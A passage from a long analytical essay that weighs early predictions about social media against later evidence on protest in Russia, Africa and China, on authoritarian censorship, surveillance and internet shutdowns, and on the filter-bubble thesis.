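In December 2011 Russians protested unexpectedly against fraud in a parliamentary election, and 133 of the 625 cities that economists studied had a demonstration on the first weekend. A 10 per cent increase in users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 21 per cent, and raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK had no effect below a certain number of users. As a check, the economists tested whether the number of VK users in 2011 was related to protests before VK existed (in 1987–92, 1997–2002 and 2005), and found no relationship. They later corrected mistakes in two control variables, and the results held.

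VK helped people who were already angry find one another. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and crowds were smaller in cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook. But VK did not turn its users against the government. If anything, the ruling party won slightly more of the vote in cities with more VK users, and political posts on the network were neutral or favourable to it on average. Shirky was therefore right about coordination here, but there was no support for the idea that information turns people against their government. The protests did not achieve their aim, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later.

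Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied whether mobile phones increased protest in Africa by comparing small areas within the same countries between 1998 and 2012. To isolate the effect of coverage, they used the fact that lightning damages phone masts, so places with more of it got coverage more slowly for reasons unrelated to politics. Their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Liberation Technology*, reports that when economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Coverage made no difference in good economic times. Information and coordination each accounted for about half of the effect. The study mostly concerns calls and texts, before smartphones spread, but it is relevant to Shirky's claim because he counted texting as social media.

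China is a harder test, since its censors remove posts that help people to organise. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, studied Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter that opened in August 2009. They used 13.2 billion posts to measure how closely each pair of cities was connected, counting only reposts on subjects other than protests and strikes. Before Weibo existed, a protest in one city did not make protests more likely over the next two days in the cities most connected to it. Afterwards, each protest added 0.17 to the expected number of other cities with a protest, an increase of 34 per cent on the daily average of 0.49. For strikes the increase was 21 per cent.

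Just before Weibo arrived, the largest weekly wave of protests reached cities with about 4 per cent of China's population. In the model, the figure for 2013 is 6 per cent without Weibo and nearly 15 per cent with it. After 2013 the government tightened its controls and Weibo's effect on protests fell by about half, though strikes, which the authorities fear less, kept spreading as before. Qin and colleagues found that most of the surviving posts described what had caused an event and how people felt about it. Knowing that others were protesting was apparently enough for protests to spread, which is close to what Shirky meant by shared awareness.

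All three studies found that digital communication increased protest in places where protest is risky. Journals prefer positive findings, so the true average effect may be somewhat smaller than the studies estimate. Still, they use quite different accidents and methods, and together they make it difficult to defend Gladwell's view that the medium hardly matters.

They also weaken his premise about weak ties. VK spread from students to their friends and families, and Facebook users mostly saw posts from people they had agreed to connect with. These networks therefore included the kind of close friends McAdam's volunteers needed, as well as many acquaintances.

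### Do the protests win?

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the Harvard political scientist Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national government or win independence. Chenoweth calls a campaign successful if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak. More than 40 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in every decade from the 1960s to about 2010, including 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent of armed ones have succeeded.

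Crowds have shrunk as well. The average campaign involved about 2 per cent of a country's population in the 1980s and 2.7 per cent in the 1990s, but since 2010 average peak participation has been only 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth doubts that tougher or cleverer governments explain most of the decline in success, and puts more weight on changes in the movements. They are smaller, they rely on marches when strikes would hurt the government more, and they organise online, which gathers people quickly but builds little lasting organisation.

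However, a falling success rate does not show that social media harm protesters. If the tools make it easier to start a campaign, more weak campaigns will start, and the average success rate can fall even if every campaign is stronger than it would otherwise have been. The number of new nonviolent campaigns did rise, from 60 between 2000 and 2009 to 96 between 2010 and 2019. At a success rate of 40 per cent, the earlier group would have produced 24 victories, and at 34 per cent the later group would produce 33. These are rough estimates, since the true rate for the 2000s may have been well above 40 per cent and some of the later campaigns had not ended. Protesters may therefore have won about as many campaigns as before while failing in many more. The same reasoning could explain why crowds became smaller on average even though VK made them larger.

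Zeynep Tufekci, a Turkish-born sociologist, gave the best-known account of how the tools could do harm in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Organisers used to spend months preparing a large march, and in that time they built trust, learned to settle disputes and found out who was reliable. A government that saw 200,000 people marching could therefore infer that it faced an organisation capable of much more. Now a crowd can gather before organisers have done any of this work. When the government refuses to yield, or offers to negotiate, nobody can speak for the crowd or get it to change tactics, so it repeats the same demonstration until people tire. Zuckerman mentions Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who outlasted the huge Gezi Park protests of 2013, as a leader who learned to discount people in the streets.

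Tufekci agrees with Gladwell that organisation matters but disagrees with him about turnout. She argues that the networks weaken movements because they are so good at bringing people out. Her evidence comes from interviews and close observation of particular movements, so it can't show how those movements would have done without the networks. The uprising in Sudan that began in December 2018 offers a hint. The government blacked out the internet, and activists went back to neighbourhood meetings, phone calls and texts. Seymour quotes a protester who thought this forced them "to organise better". President Omar al-Bashir fell in April 2019, but the army took power back in 2021, and a civil war began in 2023.

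Figures on success also depend heavily on definitions. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, puts the share of mass movements for democracy defeated since 2010 at about 90 per cent, a far higher rate of defeat than for all nonviolent campaigns against governments. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the older cross-national data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance* and found the estimates too unstable to show clearly that nonviolent campaigns do much better than violent ones. Their work does not address the decline since 2010, but it is a reason to be suspicious of small differences between decades.

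### Where the Arab Spring countries stand now

Egypt's 2011 uprising was a success by Chenoweth's definition because Mubarak resigned within weeks of the first large protests. Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012, but the army removed him a year later, and General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi has been president since 2014. Ghonim, who had helped start the protests, came to think that Facebook was excellent for rallying angry people but poor for discussing what should happen next.

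Tunisia came closest to proving the optimists right. It had a democratic constitution and competitive elections for most of a decade. Then in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and in 2024 he won re-election with about 90 per cent of the vote while leading opponents were in prison.

Libya has had rival governments for most of the years since rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi. Yemen's president stepped down in 2012, and the Houthi movement captured the capital two years later. Bahrain's monarchy crushed its protesters in 2011 and remains in power. Syria's Bashar al-Assad used military force against a largely peaceful movement and stayed in power until December 2024, when an armed offensive drove him out. His successor, Ahmed al-Sharaa, commanded the main rebel group.

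None of the six countries is a stable democracy, and in Libya and Syria armed fighters rather than protesters removed the ruler. The protests would have counted as successful in four of the six countries in 2012, but would count as successful in none of them in 2026.

### The countries that beat their own projections

Mays and Groshek asked whether countries became more democratic than their history would have suggested. Jacob Groshek had already run this test for 1994–2003, and the two repeated it for the following decade, when social media and mobile phones spread. They measured democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for the harshest autocracies to +10 for full democracies.

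They used a standard forecasting method called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). In its simplest form it predicts each year's score from the previous year's:

y(t) = c + φ·y(t − 1) + error,

where y is the logarithm of the score (adjusted so that it is positive) and the computer estimates c and φ from the country's past. For countries whose scores drifted over time, they modelled the yearly change in the score instead. They fitted the model to at least 40 years of data up to 2003 and then ran it forward to 2014, feeding each prediction into the next. This gave a projected path with a 95 per cent interval around it, and they checked whether the real score left that band.

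Of 72 countries, 54 stayed inside the band, 14 fell below it, and four (Bhutan, Kyrgyzstan, Nepal and Myanmar) rose above it and stayed there. By chance alone, about 2.5 per cent of cases should fall above such a band, or roughly two of 72 in any one year, so four is not many. The four also had very few people online when they changed. In Myanmar, 1 per cent of people used the internet in 2011, and in Nepal about the same share did in 2006.

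Mays and Groshek also reported that 45 per cent of people were online in 2014 in the 14 countries below their projections, compared with 20 per cent in the four above. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the 14 include Spain, Portugal and Lithuania, which are rich countries with widespread internet access and had the top Polity score throughout the decade. They fell below projection because the model extended their past progress beyond the top of the scale.

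The test also shows only whether a country departed from its trend, not why. If the internet had made every country a little more democratic, almost all of them would still have stayed inside their bands. The test does rule out a large and general effect, which is the effect the boldest forecasts had predicted.

The later history of the four countries does not help the optimists much either:

- Bhutan's king imposed democracy from above, on a public that was sometimes sceptical. Voters have since changed their government several times, and in 2025 Freedom House raised the country's rating to Free.
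- Myanmar's army took back power in February 2021 and has fought a civil war since. It held elections from December 2025 without Aung San Suu Kyi's party, which had won the previous ones.
- Nepal abolished its monarchy and adopted a new constitution in 2015. Ten years later young protesters brought down its government.
- Kyrgyzstan is the case in which Mays and Groshek thought the internet had probably contributed. About 10 per cent of its people were online when they drove out their president in 2005, against 0.3 per cent in neighbouring Tajikistan, where nothing changed. After another revolt in 2020, Sadyr Japarov went from prison to the presidency, increased its powers and put heavy pressure on independent media. Freedom House now rates the country Not Free.

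The most durable success thus owed least to the internet, though with four cases that could easily be chance.

### The youth-led protests of 2024 to 2026

A new wave of protests, using much better technology, has tested both sides. The New Lines Institute's *The Transformative Potential of the Global Gen Z Movement* lists 15 countries with protests led by Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards. Green European Journal's *United in Discord* reports that some people called the protests in Nepal and Morocco "Discord protests" because so much of the organising took place on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players.

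| Country | What happened to the government | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | President William Ruto withdrew his tax bill in June 2024 and stayed | He dismissed most of his cabinet; protests and killings resumed in 2025 |
| Bangladesh | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August 2024 | Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate, led an interim government; an established party won the 2026 election |
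| Indonesia | President Prabowo Subianto stayed | Parliament gave up new allowances for its members |
| Nepal | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned in September 2025 | Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, led an interim government until elections in March 2026 |
| Madagascar | President Andry Rajoelina fled in October 2025 after soldiers joined the protests | Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power and promised elections within two years |
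| Peru | Congress removed President Dina Boluarte in October 2025 | Congress removed her successor four months later |
| Morocco | The government stayed | It promised more money for health and education |

Serbia's prime minister, Miloš Vučević, also resigned in January 2025, and Bulgaria's government resigned that December, so a government or president fell in six of the 15 countries. That share is a little above Chenoweth's rate for the 2010s, but the list includes only protests large enough to attract international notice, so it is not a fair sample of all protests.

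The turnout is hard to reconcile with Gladwell's belief that online networks lead people only to low-risk gestures. In Indonesia alone, according to Democratic Erosion (2026), police arrested 4,000 people in about a week and at least ten people died. Security forces in Bangladesh killed hundreds of protesters in the summer of 2024, and others kept protesting. Many of them were students who shared campuses and dormitories, so strong ties probably contributed along with online networks.

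In the three most complete collapses, soldiers decided the outcome. Bangladesh's army would not keep enforcing a curfew against the crowds. After protesters burned Nepal's parliament building, the army stepped in and brokered talks on an interim government. In Madagascar, an elite unit changed sides. Security forces in Kenya, Morocco and Indonesia stayed loyal, and the governments survived. Chenoweth identified such defections as the main way large nonviolent movements win, and Shirky made a similar point in his account of 1989. Larger crowds make defection more likely, so social media may matter indirectly by increasing turnout, but no study has measured this effect.

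Later events favour Gladwell and Tufekci. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, found that leaderless organising helps protests spread but later makes bargaining and political transitions harder, and that youth movements rarely resolve the grievances behind them quickly. In Bangladesh, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which had governed the country several times before, won the February 2026 election. The student coalition immediately contested the result, according to Garden News' *Gen Z protests erupt globally but their political direction remains uncertain*, but its new party had won only a handful of seats. In Madagascar, a colonel took power after protesters demanded water and electricity.

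Nepal is a partial exception. Members of a Discord server debated and voted on who should lead the country, and their choice, Karki, did become interim prime minister. Tufekci's account gives little reason to expect a leaderless crowd to name someone to negotiate around, as this one did. In March 2026 voters gave a large majority to the four-year-old Rastriya Swatantra Party and its candidate Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu who had supported the protests. But the party already had local branches and members of parliament before the uprising, which helped it win. It is too early to say how it will govern.

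### A verdict on each premise

Shirky was right that cheap communication helps loosely organised people to protest, as evidence from Russia, Africa and China shows. The effects are moderate, though. VK, a Russian social network, made crowds larger in cities where people were already angry, and phones in Africa increased protest only in bad economic times.

His claim about shared awareness is probably right, though there is less evidence for it. It fits the Chinese findings best. In Russia, the network seems to have helped protesters with practical arrangements without changing what people thought of the government.

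Shirky's belief that the tools strengthen civil society over "years and decades" has not come true so far. According to Democratic Erosion, the V-Dem Institute, a project based in Sweden that measures democracy, puts 74 per cent of the world's people under autocracies in 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Much of that rise comes from V-Dem's judgement that India, with about 18 per cent of the world's population, is now an autocracy. Fifteen years is also a short time to test a claim about decades, and nobody knows how much worse things would have gone without the tools. Still, Shirky expected slow progress, and most of the countries examined here have gone backwards.

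The claim that the tools "do not hurt in the short run" remains unsettled. Protests fail more often than they used to, which could be because the tools weaken movements, as Tufekci thinks, or because more people now attempt them.

People take great risks when their friends are beside them, as Gladwell argued. But online networks also connect friends, so he was wrong to infer that these networks could not bring people to dangerous protests.

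His claim that a movement needs a hierarchy to win is half right. Crowds without one have brought down governments in Egypt, Bangladesh and Nepal, sometimes within days, but they have seldom decided who governs afterwards. That decision has usually fallen to groups that were already organised, most often an army or an established party.

Howard claimed that democracy could no longer arrive in Muslim countries without digital technology. This has become almost impossible to test, because nearly every country now has mobile phones and there are almost none without them left for comparison. Tunisia, the best example in the claim's favour, had both the technology and democracy by 2014, but has since lost its democracy while keeping the technology.

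## Would authoritarian states lose control or adapt?

Writers who disagreed about protest also disagreed about how authoritarian governments would cope with social media. Optimists thought an authoritarian state could not withstand open communication, and that shutting it off would do the state too much harm. Sceptics expected such states to learn to use the networks themselves.

### The dictator's dilemma

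The hopeful claim is called the dictator's dilemma. A government that lets people communicate freely has to answer for the gap between its account of events and what citizens can see, but if it closes the networks, it damages its economy and angers people who had no quarrel with it. Shirky preferred Asa Briggs's phrase "the conservative dilemma", because democratic governments, churches and companies face it too. Rulers can still censor and spread propaganda, but he thought both were more burdensome than ruling people who were silent to begin with.

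Shirky borrowed part of his argument from Ethan Zuckerman's "cute cat theory", which holds that few people will mind if a state blocks a tool built for dissidents, but blocking a site where everybody shares pictures of cats will annoy people who had never thought about politics. Bahrain, for example, banned Google Earth after somebody circulated a map of public land that the royal family had taken. Many more Bahrainis learned about the map because of the ban, which the government lifted after four days. Shirky also reasoned that no modern economy works without phones, so states could not shut down communications for long or over large areas.

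The ruler's choice comes down to an inequality. Closing a network pays when

d × V > C,

where d is how far the closure lowers the ruler's chance of losing power, V is what power is worth to the ruler, and C is what the closure costs the ruler. The hopeful argument is that C is high and rising as more of life moves online.

Evgeny Morozov argued that a communications blackout can be enormously valuable to a ruler. In *Texting Like It's 1989*, a chapter of his 2011 book, he wrote that many governments forced to choose between a blackout and a coup will choose the blackout. He also doubted that blackouts do much economic damage. In an exchange with Shirky in Prospect, he noted that Belarus, China and Moldova had switched off mobile coverage only where people were holding rallies, which hardly affects the economy. Citizens and businesses also bear most of the loss, while the ruler keeps the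 benefit.

### Clinton makes it policy

On 21 January 2010, nine days after Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made internet freedom an aim of American foreign policy. In *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010), she said that new technologies "do not take sides" in the struggle for freedom, so the United States would have to. She compared political blog posts to samizdat, the banned writings that dissidents in the Soviet bloc passed from hand to hand, and promised money for software that gets round censorship. She also made the economic half of the "dictator's dilemma" argument, though she did not use the phrase. She said that censorship would inevitably hurt growth, and that a company in Tunisia or Vietnam would always be worth less than an identical one in a free society.

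Four days after Hosni Mubarak resigned, Clinton (2011) predicted in *Internet Rights and Wrongs* that governments which restrict the internet would "eventually find themselves boxed in" and would have to either lift the restrictions or face growing harm from keeping them. She thought China might manage in the short term and perhaps the medium term, but that its restrictions could hold back its growth in the long term. By then the State Department had awarded more than $20 million in grants over three years and planned to award over $25 million more that year.

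Shirky accepted the dilemma but disliked the policy. He thought Iranians' ability to talk to one another mattered more than their access to American websites. He also thought software aimed at a particular government could endanger its users. His example was Haystack, which was supposed to hide Iranians' internet traffic and received an American export licence. Security experts later found that it could help the Iranian government identify individual users.

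Clinton's economic forecast has done badly so far, though it concerned the "long term" and she gave no end date. China's income per person, measured in dollars, has nearly tripled since 2010, and Vietnam's economy has grown by about 6 per cent a year. Blocking foreign rivals may even have helped China's own internet companies. Chinese growth has slowed considerably, but economists mostly blame debt, a property slump and an ageing population.

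### Diamond's more guarded hopes

In *Liberation Technology*, the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) gave this field its best-known label, which he used for any information technology that can expand political, social or economic freedom. He did not think this outcome was guaranteed. The printing press had helped the Reformation but also the centralised state, and Victorians had wrongly expected the telegraph to bring peace. Democrats and autocrats were now competing to master the new tools, and he thought political organisation and strategy would matter more than the technology in deciding who won.

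Diamond made three assessments that can be checked against later events. He described Malaysiakini, a Malaysian online newspaper that two journalists had founded in 1999 with about $9,000 of their own money. It became famous by showing that an established paper had cropped the jailed politician Anwar Ibrahim out of a photograph. Diamond thought Malaysia was possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in forty years, and that if one came, the causes would be mainly political. The ruling coalition lost power in 2018 for the first time since independence, and Anwar became prime minister in 2022. Diamond's forecast was one of the better ones of the period, though it was also one of the most hedged.

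Diamond saw merit in both the optimists' and the pessimists' views of China. In 2003, online anger over Sun Zhigang, a young man beaten to death in custody after officials detained him for lacking a residence permit, led the government to close more than 800 detention centres for migrants. Diamond also described Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto that had gathered thousands of signatures through blogs. He called the dissidents behind it a "vibrant and increasingly visible collaborative force", but that force did not last. Liu Xiaobo, the charter's best-known author, died in custody in 2017, and Xu Zhiyong, a lawyer in the case that followed Sun's death, received a 14-year sentence in 2023.

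Diamond was less cautious about Iran, writing that the internet had created the awareness and organising ability "that will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". He gave no date, and in January 2026 the Iranian government was again putting down protests by force.

### Morozov and MacKinnon: how states adapt

Morozov wrote *The Net Delusion* (2011) against what he called cyber-utopianism, the belief that online communication by its nature favours freedom. In *The New Net Delusion*, published in The New Atlantis, Geoff Shullenberger quotes Morozov's main complaint, that the utopians had not predicted how useful the internet would be for propaganda, how well dictators would use it for surveillance, or how sophisticated censorship would become. Morozov also argued that people with an open connection may prefer entertainment, such as funny videos, to politics.

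He thought Clinton's Cold War comparisons hid all of this. People could only read a smuggled photocopy and pass it on. They can read and share material on the internet too, but a government can also use it to watch, mislead and entertain them. In Iran, government supporters posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to name them. Some Iranians returning from abroad reported that police at Tehran's airport had made them log in to Facebook.

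Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing, described networked authoritarianism in *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (2010) as a system of control in which one party stays in power while people argue about the country's problems online. The government follows the arguments and sometimes acts on them. Citizens feel much freer than before, but no court protects them if the authorities decide they are a threat.

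Private companies do much of the censorship in China, and they lose their licences if they fail to police their users. In 2008 MacKinnon posted sensitive material on fifteen Chinese blogging services and found that each censored differently. Some blocked a post at once, some held it for staff to check, and some deleted it hours later. The state also paid people, at least 280,000 by one researcher's estimate, to post favourable comments. MacKinnon used a distinction from the political scientist Yongnian Zheng to explain which campaigns the state tolerates. Campaigns that ask officials to fix a problem often succeed and can make the party look responsive, while the state crushes campaigns to end one-party rule.

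### Warnings without dates

Hardly any of these claims had a deadline. Clinton and Diamond both wrote "eventually". Nicholas Kristof of the *New York Times* wrote in 2005 that China's leaders were digging the Communist Party's grave by giving people broadband, but he gave no date. The closest to a dated political forecast is *How to Oust the World's Last Dictators by 2025*, the subtitle of a 2003 book by Mark Palmer, a former American ambassador. Palmer was offering a plan, which covered 45 rulers. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies at the end of 2024.

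Clinton put a date on one forecast, saying that nearly 5 billion more people would come online within twenty years. About 4 billion had done so by 2025. As with the forecasts of military technology, the prediction about the spread of internet access has held up much better than the ones about politics.

Morozov and MacKinnon mostly wrote warnings. In an April 2011 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, MacKinnon called it "unwise to assume" that internet access is enough to democratise a repressive state. She also worried that other governments, such as Iran's, would copy China and that controls in Russia were helping to erode democracy there. Both worries proved justified. But a warning that something could happen is hard to get wrong, which partly explains the sceptics' good record.

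According to Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, the critics Patrick Meier, Mary Joyce and Adam Thierer all thought Morozov relied too much on stories and too little on data or theory. Henry Farrell (2011), a political scientist reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, admired its attack on Washington's optimism. But he thought Morozov demanded proof from his opponents while offering "rather shaky" evidence that the internet might favour dictators. Slee replied that Morozov had written quickly against a consensus that nobody else was challenging.

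The critics had a point, but little better evidence existed at the time. In *From Evidence to Model*, a draft chapter reviewing the research, Meier (2011) quoted another scholar's view that separating technology's effects on states and activists was "exceedingly difficult". Researchers have since tested each of Morozov's mechanisms separately.

### What Chinese censors delete

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors had reached them, then checked which were later deleted. About 13 per cent were. Posts that attacked the government or its leaders, even harshly, were no more likely to be deleted than posts that praised them. Censors targeted posts connected with crowds gathering, whether or not they criticised the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, they deleted posts about a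 rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off panic buying in one province. The three researchers later submitted their own posts at random to sites across China and found the same pattern.

The dictator's dilemma assumes that a state must either tolerate open discussion or accept the harm of shutting it down. Chinese censorship does not fit this assumption well, because censors left most discussion alone and removed the posts that helped people gather. Leaving criticism online also lets the central government see which local officials people hate.

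Other researchers think the censors are less tolerant than this. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the criticism left online was a response to official requests for comment, and that unsolicited criticism was more likely to be censored. The censors also missed a lot, as the spread of protests through Weibo shows.

Censorship can still backfire in the way Shirky described when a government suddenly blocks a service people already use. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014, many users installed software to get around the block and then also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. China avoids most of this problem by blocking foreign services early, while few people depend on them, and by letting Chinese companies build substitutes.

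### Distraction and propaganda

Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested whether people want the information that censors hide. They followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months and offered some of them free software for reaching the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those students never activated it, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news sites.

Some students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including cash-prize quizzes on what foreign newspapers had reported. They kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They learned more, became more critical of the government and were more likely to plan to leave China. But they passed little of what they learned on to their roommates.

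These results partly support both sides. Access alone changed almost nothing, as Morozov had expected, which counts against the early American policy of paying for software to get round firewalls. But the students' lack of interest could be overcome, and the information changed minds once they read it. Students at elite universities have a lot to lose from political trouble, however, so other Chinese people might react differently.

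King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. The leaked posts praised the country, its history and its heroes, and they came in bursts at moments when people might have gathered to protest. Almost none argued with critics, though most observers had assumed that paid commentators did so. The posts were apparently meant to change the subject, which combines two of Morozov's mechanisms, propaganda and distraction. The study does not show how well this worked.

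### Surveillance and violence

In her 2011 speech, Clinton mentioned that Syria had just lifted a three-year ban on Facebook and YouTube while imprisoning a teenage blogger. She thought the government could not sustain this contradiction. The political scientist Anita Gohdes has found evidence for a less hopeful view. She classified records of killings by the Syrian state as targeted at particular people or indiscriminate, and compared them with internet access in each area. Killings were more often targeted where people had more access, and more often indiscriminate where the government restricted it.

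Her explanation is that security services can use an open network to identify their opponents. Cutting access makes organising harder, but the state loses that intelligence. The dictator's dilemma leaves out this loss, which gives a brutal government a reason to keep people online. The evidence comes from a civil war, in which fighting also damages networks, so it may not apply to quieter dictatorships.

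In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød used network traffic to measure internet use in cities across more than 60 autocracies, then matched it with reports of protests. Cities with more internet use had fewer protests overall, but once a protest had begun, it was more likely to continue and spread in those cities. Weidmann and Rød think that autocrats shape the network as it grows and use it to prevent unrest, but lose some of that advantage once a crowd is on the street.

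This seems to conflict with the studies of Russia and Africa, in which digital communication increased protest. Those studies isolated the effect of one network or of phone coverage, while Weidmann and Rød measured internet use as a whole, including whatever governments did with it. They also had no natural experiment like the one at Durov's university, so they could not rule out other explanations, for example that richer cities are both better connected and more content.

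Better evidence on surveillance comes from China. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments there bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. They also found that places that had bought more had less unrest afterwards, even when conditions favoured it.

Morozov suggested that dictatorships might use personal data to identify likely dissidents in advance. Farrell called this "fantasy", arguing that the methods advertisers use are far too imprecise. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, later built such a system. According to a leaked official bulletin, in one week of June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. Farrell was probably right that no such system can identify dissidents accurately, but he was wrong to think this would stop a government from using one, because the police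 in Xinjiang were willing to lock up innocent people.

### Shutdowns

Egypt in 2011 is the standard example of an internet shutdown that failed. Navid Hassanpour (2014), in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, found that the protests spread to more places on 28 January, the day the government cut the connections. He suggested that the shutdown alerted people who had been ignoring the unrest, sent them outside to find out what was happening, and left groups to organise in their own neighbourhoods, where the police had more trouble controlling them. On this account, the shutdown strengthened the protests, so it would have been a mistake even if it had cost nothing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at about $90 million.

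However, 28 January was also a Friday, and the organisers had already called a large protest for after midday prayers. Hassanpour studied a single case, and the effect of the shutdown is hard to separate from that of the day. Iran also shut down its networks in 2009, and the protests there ended.

Egypt's experience has not deterred governments from shutting down the internet. Access Now and its partners counted 213 shutdowns in 2019. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports 289 in 2023, 304 in 2024 and a record 313 in 2025, in 52 countries. Some of the increase may come from better monitoring, since the coalition behind the count has grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). War has been the most common trigger for three years running, according to Media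 Rights Agenda's summary of the findings, so many of these shutdowns have little to do with protest.

Shirky was right that most shutdowns would be short. The Internet Society, which counts fewer shutdowns than Access Now, recorded 916 between 2019 and 2025, and *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports that 70.8 per cent lasted a day or less. India, which has an elected government, accounts for nearly half of the total, which supports his view that dictators are not the only ones who face the dilemma. He also expected the need to keep shutdowns short to make them less effective, but a day is often long enough to break up a rally. Some governments can also keep a shutdown going. China cut off Xinjiang, which had under 2 per cent of the country's people, for ten months after riots in 2009. Of the shutdowns that Access Now counted in 2025, 75 were still in force when 2026 began, including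 lasting blocks on particular platforms.

The dilemma can still bring down a government. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the state. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption, and the ban brought them onto the streets. The prime minister resigned five days after the order. The cute cat theory predicts almost exactly this, though Nepal's government had to face voters and the army would not keep it in power by force.

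On 8 January 2026, during widespread protests, Iran's government cut nearly all connections. More than 90 hours later Iranians were still offline, and the authorities were reportedly trying to block the satellite service Starlink as well, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). Security forces killed thousands of people, and the protests subsided. Iran had spent more than a decade building a domestic network that can keep banks and public services running without the outside world, which makes a blackout less disruptive. The shutdown also made it harder to document the killing, and gave the government a way to delay the images of brutality that Diamond had expected to weaken it.

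### Freedom in decline, and what that proves

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* found that political rights and civil liberties worsened in 60 countries during 2024 and improved in 34, the nineteenth consecutive year of decline. Its November 2025 report on internet freedom, which covers 72 countries, found that conditions had worsened in 28 and improved in 17, and that the global score had fallen for the fifteenth year in a row. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in two decades that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

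These figures are strong evidence against forecasts that autocracies would be disappearing by now. They don't prove Morozov right, because he claimed that the internet helps dictators stay in power, and the world could have become less free for other reasons.

Social media cannot have started the global decline in freedom, which Freedom House dates from 2006, when few people used them. Much of the decline has also happened in countries such as Hungary, where elected leaders weakened courts, newspapers and electoral commissions, whereas Morozov was writing mainly about established dictatorships. China's growing wealth, and Chinese and Russian help for friendly governments, would probably have strengthened autocracies even without social media.

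A proper test would compare autocracies that invested heavily in digital control with similar ones that did not. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, comes close to this. They found that autocracies which use more digital repression face a lower risk of protest, and that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since. This is the best cross-country evidence for Morozov's view, but governments that can afford such tools are also richer and better organised, and might have lasted anyway.

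## Would personalised feeds divide democratic publics?

The best-known warning about democracies came from Eli Pariser, an American activist who had run the left-wing campaign group MoveOn. In *The Filter Bubble*, published in May 2011, he argued that Google, Facebook and other companies were using software to guess what each person would click on, which gave every user a private version of the world. He warned that people would meet fewer views they disagreed with and that democracy would suffer.

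### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Pariser's argument built on the work of Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who had been writing about the danger since 2001. *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* (Sunstein, 2007) starts from "the Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs personally, which the technologist Nicholas Negroponte had predicted in 1995. Sunstein thought it was arriving and expected it to cause "enclave extremism", in which people who hear only from those who agree with them come to hold more extreme versions of their existing views.

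Sunstein's evidence came from a 2005 experiment in Colorado. Researchers put about 60 people into groups of five or six, some all liberal and some all conservative, and had them talk for 15 minutes about civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a climate treaty. In anonymous answers afterwards, members of almost every group held more extreme views than before and agreed with one another more. Sunstein gave three reasons. People in like-minded groups hear mostly arguments for their own side, they want the others to think well of them, and they grow more confident when others share a view they had held only tentatively. He added that such groups can do good, and that the anti-slavery and civil-rights movements had grown out of them.

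However, the experiment used face-to-face conversations among a few people, which are quite different from scrolling through a feed, and it measured opinions immediately afterwards. In *Different Media*, the sociologist Ronald Jacobs replied to Sunstein that extremist groups had existed and recruited successfully before the internet.

Pariser was more worried about selection that people had not asked for. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book, argues that Fox News viewers know what they have chosen, whereas each person is alone in a filter bubble, cannot see how it works and never decided to enter it. His own evidence was slight. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Eli Pariser on “The Filter Bubble”*, he said that conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on progressive links. He had also asked two friends to search Google for "Egypt" during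 the uprising, and one got news of the protests while the other got travel sites.

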